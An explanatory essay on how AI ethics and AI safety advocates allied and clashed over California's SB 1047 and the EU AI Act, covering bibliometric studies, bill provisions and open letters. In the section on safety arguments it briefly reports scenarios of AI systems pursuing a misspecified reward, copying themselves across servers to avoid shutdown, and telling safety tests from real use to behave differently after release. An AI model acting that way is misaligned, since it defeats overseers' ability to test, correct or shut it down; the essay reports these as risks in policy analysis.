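# Alliances and Clashes Between AI Ethics and AI Safety Advocates over SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

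## Who the two camps are and what the two laws do

AI ethics advocates and AI safety advocates are two loose groups of researchers and campaigners who want governments to regulate the companies that build AI, but for different reasons. AI ethics advocates prioritize the harm that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few firms. AI safety advocates prioritize the catastrophic harm that highly capable systems might cause, either because someone misuses them (to build a biological weapon, for example) or because people lose control of a system that acts on its own.

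Members of both groups campaigned over the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The California legislature passed SB 1047 that same month, and the governor vetoed it in September. Large technology companies lobbied against SB 1047 and parts of the AI Act, so the two groups had a common opponent. Whether that made them allies depends partly on who counts as a member of each group.

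### The camps and their neighbours

The ethics side includes the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 after her departure from Google, and the AI Now Institute, a New York policy research organisation that studies the power of large technology firms. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, two American non-profits, are on the safety side. Each published a widely signed open letter about advanced AI in 2023.

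The two sides also come from different intellectual traditions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to look for an objective that its designers specified badly. An ethics researcher tends to look at inequities in the data and institutions around the system, and to ask whose interests the objective served. Roytburg and Miller reduce this difference to control versus justice, which may be too simple. Sorting people by their stated priority is imprecise, because many who work on one set of harms also take the other seriously.

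Many of the organisations that lobbied on the two laws belong to neither camp by default. Digital-rights groups such as European Digital Rights defend privacy and free expression. Unions such as SAG-AFTRA, which represents American performers, bargain for their members. Consumer groups protect buyers, and antitrust groups such as the Open Markets Institute oppose monopoly in any industry. All of them had positions on technology companies long before general-purpose AI, and they can support a safety bill one year and oppose another the next without changing their views. Antitrust groups are the hardest to separate from the ethics camp, because concentrated power is also one of that camp's priorities. The distinction still matters, because an observer who counts a union's endorsement of a safety bill as support from the ethics camp will mistake a deal between safety advocates and a union for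 an alliance between the two camps.

### How separate the two research communities are

Two bibliometric studies have tried to measure how separate the two camps are in their published research. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched a list of safety or ethics keywords and used a language model to remove false matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed a paper as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all its matches came from one list, and only 9.5% of papers were mixed. They then built a network of people with more than one paper, linking any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of the links join authors of the same category, a tendency that network researchers call homophily.

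Other numbers in the same paper make the split look less clean. Of the 4,564 regular contributors in the network, 51% had used both vocabularies. Roytburg and Miller also measured the share of author pairs connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. For pairs with one author from each field, the share is 16.9%, below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. It is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so on this measure ethics researchers are slightly harder to connect with one another than with safety researchers.

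In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller also warn that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The table behind this claim covers authors instead, and the best-connected 5% of them lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two sides. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure fell only to 86.4%. A small number of prolific people hold this network together however one divides it, so the figure is weak evidence about ethics and safety in particular.

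Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers say about the other field, rather than who wrote them. The ethics half (1,775) consists of the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled the safety half (1,780) from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how substantively it engages with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework.

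Most papers (95.4%) scored low on both scales, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without discussing the tension between them, 59 engaged with the other field and tried to combine its concerns with their own, and 32 confronted it. Confrontation was rare in both fields but more than four times as common among ethics papers as among safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%). Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Still, papers in both fields raised concerns about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and missing information about training data.

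The 95.4% needs careful reading because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, which their scores cannot detect. A paper on the internal circuits of a neural network that has no occasion to mention discrimination is counted the same as one whose author avoids the subject on purpose. The check on the language model's scores is also weaker than the final agreement suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and the initial agreement was modest (0.48 and 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They then read the model's reasons and revised their own scores where they found these persuasive, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62.

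Neither study measures political alliance, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left lobbying and funding out of their analysis. Organisations that have never published together can campaign for the same clause, and co-authors can testify on opposite sides of a bill. The word "safety" also covers more in these samples than it does in politics. Roytburg and Miller gave their filter, as an example of a safety paper, one on a method that makes language models produce less harmful content, but a researcher who writes such a paper may have no view on catastrophe. At most, the two studies show that advocates who wanted a joint campaign had few existing research ties to build on and probably had to find partners some other way.

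### SB 1047 as passed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a small class of very expensive models. It covered a model if training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in total and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation. Because a model had to meet both thresholds, some models would have fallen outside the law as computing became cheaper.

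The duties all revolved around "critical harm", which the bill defined through four kinds of event:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it;
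- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Discrimination, surveillance and job loss do not appear on the list, and the last item could hardly cover them. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) contrasts the bill with Colorado legislation that requires developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047 did not change such laws or any other existing duties.

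Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of that protocol and give the attorney general the full version on request. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would also have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance each year, report any safety incident within 72 hours, and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor annually. The bill would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations or dangerous models to the state.

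The bill left enforcement to the attorney general, who could sue for damages and court orders. Developers faced civil penalties only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalties could not exceed 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, or 30% for later ones. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

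One section of SB 1047 made a place for the ethics camp's concerns. It set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and listed labour organisations, ethicists and consumer advocates among the people who could sit on it, but the section would take effect only if the legislature later funded it. The nine-member board that would approve the rules for frontier models had reserved seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and for the industry and the open-source community, but none for labour or civil rights.

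### The AI Act's two tiers

The AI Act is much broader than SB 1047. It bans some uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment. The initial draft had no rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many distinct tasks and go into many products, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The final Act includes them and sorts these models into two tiers.

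All GPAI providers fall under the lower tier. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* classifies a model as GPAI if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language. According to the Commission's *Article 53* page, providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

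The Act's upper tier covers models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that qualify it for this tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is a tenth of the Californian figure and has no minimum cost. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Upper-tier providers must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) also lists model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, among their duties.

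The compute threshold has quickly become outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and governments had urged it to. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page.

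The definition of systemic risk matters more to relations between the two camps than the numerical threshold. The AI Act's wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu ties systemic risk to a model's reach or to its actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models, alongside harmful discrimination and disinformation at scale. An ethics advocate and a safety advocate could therefore ask for the same duty under the same article to address different harms. In California, an ethics advocate who supported SB 1047 had to do so for its provisions on matters other than catastrophic risk, or because catastrophic risk seemed worth a law too. The broad European definition did not settle how many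 of these risks providers must act on, and the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide from 2025, reopened that question.

### Timeline

- 21 April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act, without rules for GPAI models.
- March and May 2023: The Future of Life Institute and then the Center for AI Safety publish their open letters.
- 9 December 2023: Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agree on the AI Act, including the two tiers.
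- 7 February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- 28 and 29 August 2024: The California Assembly and then the Senate pass SB 1047.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it.
- 2 August 2025: The duties of GPAI providers begin to apply.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
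- 2 August 2026: The date set for the Commission's powers to enforce the GPAI duties to begin.

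## Why safety advocates put catastrophic risk first

AI safety advocates argue that AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, that some of the harm they could do would be irreversible or too large for anyone to compensate, and that competition pushes developers to take less care than they otherwise would. They conclude that regulation should require developers to test and secure their most capable models before harm occurs. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2023) makes the same argument. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

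A pandemic that kills millions of people now alive is bad enough to support the argument without longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have a further reason to accept the argument, because extinction would also prevent all future lives.

### Capabilities are rising quickly

In 2023, Bengio and colleagues relied largely on trends in the inputs to AI models. Each year, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. If those rates multiply, the effective computing power behind a leading model grows about tenfold a year. Bengio and colleagues saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. But these trends are indirect evidence, since nobody can tell from a tenfold increase in computing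 power what the next model will be able to do.

Newer evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on tasks that people have also completed and rates each task by how long it took a person. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

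The update shows uneven progress. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

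Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in messy, real work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the research tasks AI can complete are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than those trends predicted.

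Naam's data count against forecasts of imminent superintelligence more than against the claim that dangerous capabilities are growing. A program can check whether a cyberattack worked, so hacking is closer to coding than to choosing a research direction. Fattahi (2026), summarising the expert report *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that AI agents have reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. The evidence is weaker for a system that could outmanoeuvre whole institutions, which would take a lot of judgement.

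### Some harms would be irreversible

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use engineered pandemics as one of their main examples in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. A pathogen spreads on its own after release. They note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its detection. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and access to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to increase that number greatly. If one research team publishes a model that others can adapt for weapons, the team cannot take it back.

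Loss of control is the other main example. Developers train AI systems with a reward signal that usually doesn't capture everything they want, so a system may learn to pursue what the signal rewards instead of what they intended. Bengio and colleagues worry that a capable system of this kind could copy itself across servers to avoid shutdown.

Safety advocates think liability alone is not enough to deal with catastrophic risk. Courts usually deal with dangerous products by making the manufacturer pay after the harm is done, which only works if the victims survive to sue and the manufacturer can afford to compensate them. No AI company could pay for the damage from a global pandemic, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim.

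Most of this evidence consists of analogies and scenarios. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. To use any of them as a weapon, someone would still have to make and spread the chemical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree on how extreme risks would arise. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that some sceptics think the technology is too immature to threaten humanity and worry more about biased and incorrect answers.

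Safety advocates reply that preparing too early does far less harm than preparing too late. This argument is persuasive only if the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) cites a 2022 survey of over 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. The survey shows the worry is common among experts, but they had no past cases to check their estimates against.

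### Competition discourages caution

Hendrycks and colleagues support this claim with examples of industrial disasters. Ford designed the Pinto in only 25 months under growing competition from imports, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people. The owner of the Bhopal plant had cut spending on maintenance and training before the gas leak there in 1984. Hendrycks and colleagues see the same pressure in AI, and quote Microsoft's chief executive, who said "A race starts today" when the company launched its AI search engine in 2023.

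These examples are weaker than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues picked disasters and then looked for competition behind them, so their examples cannot show how often competitive industries stay safe. Bhopal also fits poorly because the company was cutting costs as profits fell, not racing a rival to market. Chernobyl, which the paper mentions elsewhere, happened in a state monopoly.

A better argument is that no developer can safely slow down alone. A company that spends an extra six months on testing may lose customers and investors to a rival that does not, so even a cautious company may need a rule that binds everyone. But opponents of regulation can use the same reasoning to argue that rules in one country will let developers elsewhere get ahead.

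*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the idea that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most cognitive work, wins everything. Even if the system followed its developers' intentions, a person or group in control of it could still misuse it and cause a catastrophe. The winner would therefore still be in danger, and has less reason to race than the winner-takes-all view suggests. But companies and governments will keep racing as long as they believe the winner will gain a decisive advantage.

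### Developers should test and secure models first

Bengio and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof. Before taking a risky step, a developer would present a "safety case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay within limits set by the government. Aviation and medical-device companies already do this. Developers know their own systems best, and governments may not be able to build the necessary expertise quickly. The approach also suits people who disagree about how fast AI will improve, because a developer can more easily show that a weak system is safe.

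The main difficulty is that the tests are not very good. Bengio and colleagues say that evaluations can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. Newer models have made this worse. Fattahi reports that some have learned to distinguish safety tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently after release.

Bengio and colleagues respond that decisions should leave large safety margins and that developers should bear the burden of the uncertainty. This position is consistent, but if nobody can show that a very capable model is safe, requiring developers to show it would amount to a ban. Security duties are easier to defend because a company can protect a model from theft without knowing exactly what the model can do.

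### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought this case to a wide public. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month. Under the proposal, the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

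The letter did not explain how to verify a pause or measure whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on training computation, which the institute considered a good proxy for a model's power. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. *Policymaking in the Pause* cited an outside estimate of about eight times as much as the next closest model, so the limit would have affected very few companies. The institute conceded that its policy requests would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

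Those requests were for:

- regulators dedicated to AI;
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and other ways to identify synthetic content and trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm caused by AI;
- public funding for technical safety research;
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both signed it. Other signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, a few of which later turned out to be fake. By September there were more than 30,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires,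 Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). A few researchers at Google DeepMind signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. No pause followed, and on 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that competition had intensified.

Much of the letter could have come from an ethics advocate. It asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. Its first footnote cited a well-known critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who objected to the letter within days. The institute's FAQs also listed discrimination, the concentration of economic power and environmental damage among the harms AI already causes.

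The two camps overlapped more in their worries than in the main demand, a six-month pause on larger models. The pause would have left every system already on the market in use, including those that discriminated or spread falsehoods. Several of the policy requests, such as liability and watermarking, would have done more about present harms, but the title and the headlines focused on the pause.

### The one-sentence statement

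On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text, the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, and does not mention propaganda, jobs or corporate power.

More than 350 people signed the extinction statement, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), executives from Microsoft also signed, but no leaders from Meta did. A signature alone is weak evidence of which camp a person belongs to. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, signed the statement and later co-wrote the study of how rarely ethics and safety papers engage with each other.

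Company heads could sign the statement because it required nothing of them, whereas following the pause letter would have meant stopping their next training runs. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks and remedies, and that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". The company heads may still have been sincere. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, had already supported government licences for the makers of the largest models. But Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies kept improving a technology they feared so much, and Bender called the warning a distraction from the companies' own practices.

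In the press release, the center did say that society must address the harms AI already causes. But newspapers quoted the statement instead, and people who read only the statement would not have known this.

### Why this view favours laws on the largest models

If the worst harm comes from capabilities nobody has seen before, regulators should look first at the models most likely to have them. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to give priority to scrutinizing the few most powerful systems, and to keep rules light for small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. Computing power is also easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, because officials can measure it and only a few companies supply the advanced chips. A law with a high compute threshold applies to a small number of rich companies, so its supporters can tell start-ups and universities that it will not affect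 them. SB 1047 closely followed this reasoning.

Such a law leaves out most of the harms that concern ethics advocates. A credit-scoring system that discriminates against an ethnic group, or a facial recognition system that leads police to arrest an innocent person, can run on a model far below the threshold. *Policymaking in the Pause*, by the Future of Life Institute, gives both examples and recommends audits for any model likely to affect people's rights, as well as for models trained with large amounts of compute. Safety advocates could therefore support broader rules, even though their main argument did not require them.

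Some catastrophic risks fall outside these laws too. The system that proposed 40,000 chemical agents was a specialised drug-design tool, not a large general-purpose model. Fattahi reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. A threshold set for the largest language models would probably miss many of these tools.

A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If algorithms keep becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in five years, well below the thresholds in both SB 1047 and the AI Act. The law would still apply to the newest and largest models, but developers could build models with older dangerous capabilities without meeting any of its duties.

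## Why ethics advocates put present harms and corporate power first

AI ethics advocates argue that companies already do serious harm with AI, that the harm follows from business decisions, and that regulators should therefore begin with those companies. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this case in their reply to the pause letter. DAIR (2023) published the reply on 31 March, three days after the letter appeared.

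All four had reason to reply, because the Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited their peer-reviewed 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", in support of a warning they did not share. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together according to patterns in its training text without understanding them. According to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, none of the paper's concerns was that AI might become too powerful. Bender worried that language models concentrate power, reproduce oppression, pollute the supply of information and waste energy.

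### The reply to the pause letter

Gebru and her co-authors start from the view that the people who build automated systems and put them to use are responsible for the harm those systems do. They write that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They object to phrases such as "powerful digital minds" because readers who imagine a mind behind the text will trust it too easily, and because a system that seems to act on its own draws blame away from the company that made it.

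This is a good argument about blame, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the systems are. A company can be fully responsible for something it cannot control, as the owner of a chemical plant is responsible for a leak. The safety argument doesn't depend on AI having a mind either. Bengio and colleagues worry about systems that pursue a badly chosen reward. They also want developers to carry the burden of proof, so the two camps agree more about who should answer for harm than their vocabulary suggests.

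The authors also accuse the letter's drafters of ignoring every harm that AI was already causing. They name worker exploitation, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian, made the same complaint to Popular Science, pointing to Kenyan contractors who had reviewed graphic content for poverty-level wages to improve ChatGPT.

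The accusation is partly unfair. The pause letter included questions about propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, and a call for watermarking. But it presented propaganda and job loss as choices society still had to make, and left out the people the industry had already hurt.

The remaining dispute is over who should make decisions about AI. Gebru and her co-authors agreed with the letter that "unelected tech leaders" should not make them, but they also objected to leaving them to academics, many of whom depend on Silicon Valley money. They wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, including immigrants under automated surveillance at borders, gig workers, and artists whose work companies take for profit. They did not explain how these people would take part, which makes the demand hard to turn into law. SB 1047's board for frontier models still clearly would not have met it,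 because no seats were reserved for labour or civil rights representatives.

Bender returned to this question in the autumn of 2026, after a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news coverage. Journalists treated people inside the industry as authorities on its dangers and gave outside critics far less attention.

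### What the authors accepted and what they wanted instead

Besides the line about tech leaders, Gebru and her co-authors accepted the letter's proposal for provenance and watermarking systems, which help people tell real media from synthetic media. They had proposed such measures themselves in the 2021 paper. In place of a pause, DAIR called for regulation that would:

- make it clear to people whenever they encounter synthetic media;
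- require companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures;
- hold builders accountable for what their products generate;
- prevent exploitative labour practices.

These demands apply to models of any size, so a start-up with a small image generator would have the same duties as OpenAI, whereas the pause would have affected only a handful of companies. They also suit a legislature better than a pause, because each resembles something governments already require of other industries, such as product labels, liability and workplace rules.

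Safety advocates could accept most of the list. A developer who is liable for harmful outputs has a reason to test before release, and an auditor can do little without documentation. Disclosure is the likely source of disagreement. The statement does not specify whether companies should disclose their architectures to the public or only to a regulator, and safety advocates who fear misuse would probably insist that the architectures of the most capable models go only to a regulator.

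### Why corporate power comes first

Concentrated power is one of several issues in the 2023 statement, but the AI Now Institute considers it the main problem. The institute's report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), to which Gebru contributed, traces it to the discovery, around 2012, that existing algorithms improved substantially with more data and computing power. The largest technology companies already had both, and they hired many of the researchers who knew how to use them. They also controlled the routes to customers.

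New companies did little to change this. OpenAI relies on backing from Microsoft, and Anthropic on backing from Amazon and Google. When the US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that even a famous start-up struggles to reach users without a larger firm's infrastructure.

Ethics advocates also point out that banks, employers and immigration authorities choose AI systems and use them on people who often don't know about it and cannot opt out or appeal. Nurses have had to fight for a say over AI in hospitals, and parents over facial recognition in classrooms, and they have often been given only a nominal role in the decisions.

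Brennan and colleagues say their case holds "whether or not the technology even works well", and this is its main strength. A hiring tool that misjudges applicants harms them, but an accurate tool that monitors every minute of a warehouse worker's shift may also do harm. In June 2025, Brennan and colleagues also called the AI market a bubble and saw no profitable uses on the horizon. Their argument doesn't depend on that forecast, because if the companies make a great deal of money, they will have more power.

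War provides a stark example of harm from an AI system that works as its users intend. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* (October 2026) cites a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Nobody had lost control of the tool, so research on making AI follow its operators' instructions would not have helped the people on those lists, and might have made the tool more effective against them.

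Based on this diagnosis, AI Now wants a "zero trust" agenda, with firm prohibitions on the most harmful uses, rules for every stage from development to deployment, and no self-evaluation by companies. It considers organised workers the best protection, because they can influence how an employer uses AI. It also supports antitrust remedies such as the forced sale of parts of Google.

Antitrust could divide the two camps. Safety advocates may fear that breaking up the largest firms would add competitors to the AI race. Brennan and colleagues partly answer this concern because they reject the pursuit of ever larger models and want rules that bind every company. But a court can break up a monopoly even if no such rules exist. Concentration also creates safety problems. If banks, hospitals and schools all use the same cloud provider, a single failure at that provider will affect them all.

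### The critique of longtermism

The 2023 statement calls longtermism a "dangerous ideology". It associates the Future of Life Institute with a vision in which people become posthuman, settle space and create trillions of digital people.

Ethics advocates worry that present harms will seem unimportant when weighed against a very large future population. If 10 trillion people could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10 million lives on average. Hardly any campaign against wage theft or wrongful arrest could match that. Torres, a former longtermist, argues that such reasoning would permit neglecting or even harming people alive today for the sake of people who may never exist.

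Gebru and Torres developed the critique in a 2024 paper, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym covers seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward in various ways to enhanced humans, superhuman machines and life in space. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists try to do good more effectively. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements supply the motive for building AGI, and that they descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and retain its discriminatory attitudes. They also argue that the builders of AGI use the language of safety to escape accountability.

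One reply is that many people who fear an AI catastrophe don't hold the beliefs grouped under the label "TESCREAL". Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label picks out some shared assumptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen regards delay as deadly, yet both expect AI to transform the future. But an effective altruist can worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Most people who worry about AI expect very powerful systems within decades and think the danger is substantial, so their concern doesn't rely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous future population. A 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone in the future.

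Philosophy matters to this dispute, although Brennan concludes that it hardly does and that the disagreement is about facts. Two people who agree on the 1% can still disagree about how much money to move from fighting malaria or discrimination to AI safety, and the one who counts future generations will usually move more. Longtermists also consider extinction far worse than a disaster with survivors, so their philosophy affects which catastrophes they try hardest to prevent.

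The eugenics argument is weak for a different reason. The origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who helped develop modern statistics, were eugenicists, and researchers who study racial discrimination still use their methods. An estimate of how likely an AI system is to help someone build a weapon should be judged on the evidence. The history is still a reason to check whose suffering a movement tends to overlook and to ask who gets to define a good future.

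Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they argue that nobody can properly test an "undefined" system for safety. Engineers test a product against a specification. A program that reads chest X-rays has a known task, known users and an error rate that a hospital can measure, but a system meant to do everything has no such specification. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports their conclusion that researchers should build systems with a well-defined scope.

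*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) takes a similar position without tracing an intellectual history. It recommends specific engineering and social goals, a variety of research approaches, and a larger role for other disciplines and communities.

The critics are closer to safety advocates on whether AGI can be tested than either side usually admits. Bengio and colleagues concede that current tests cannot rule out dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Someone who thinks AGI is untestable has little reason to oppose such a ban, apart from disliking its other supporters.

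Torres rejects longtermism completely but still writes, in passages that Ozy Brennan quotes, that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technology keeps developing at the current rate. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which would be longer than the pause proposed in the pause letter.

### Unreal, less urgent, or a matter of corporate power

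Critics of the safety camp often conflate three claims about catastrophic risk from AI: that it is unreal, that it is real but less urgent than present harm, and that the best way to reduce it is to curb corporate power now. The phrase "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'" in the 2023 statement suggests that the risk is unreal. The statement's call to focus on present exploitation is about priorities, and would make sense even if the risk were real. The statement also calls for regulation to shape what corporations do, but never claims that this would prevent a catastrophe. Each of the three claims leaves a different amount of room for a coalition with the safety camp.

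Some ethics advocates put present harms first because they think the risk of an AI apocalypse is unreal, a view Bender still held in September 2026. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) describe people who predict doom and people who promise abundance as two sides of one coin, since both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. They regard fear of an apocalypse as the large technology companies' narrative, and they mock the "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" that had formed around this fear, a reference to Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left.

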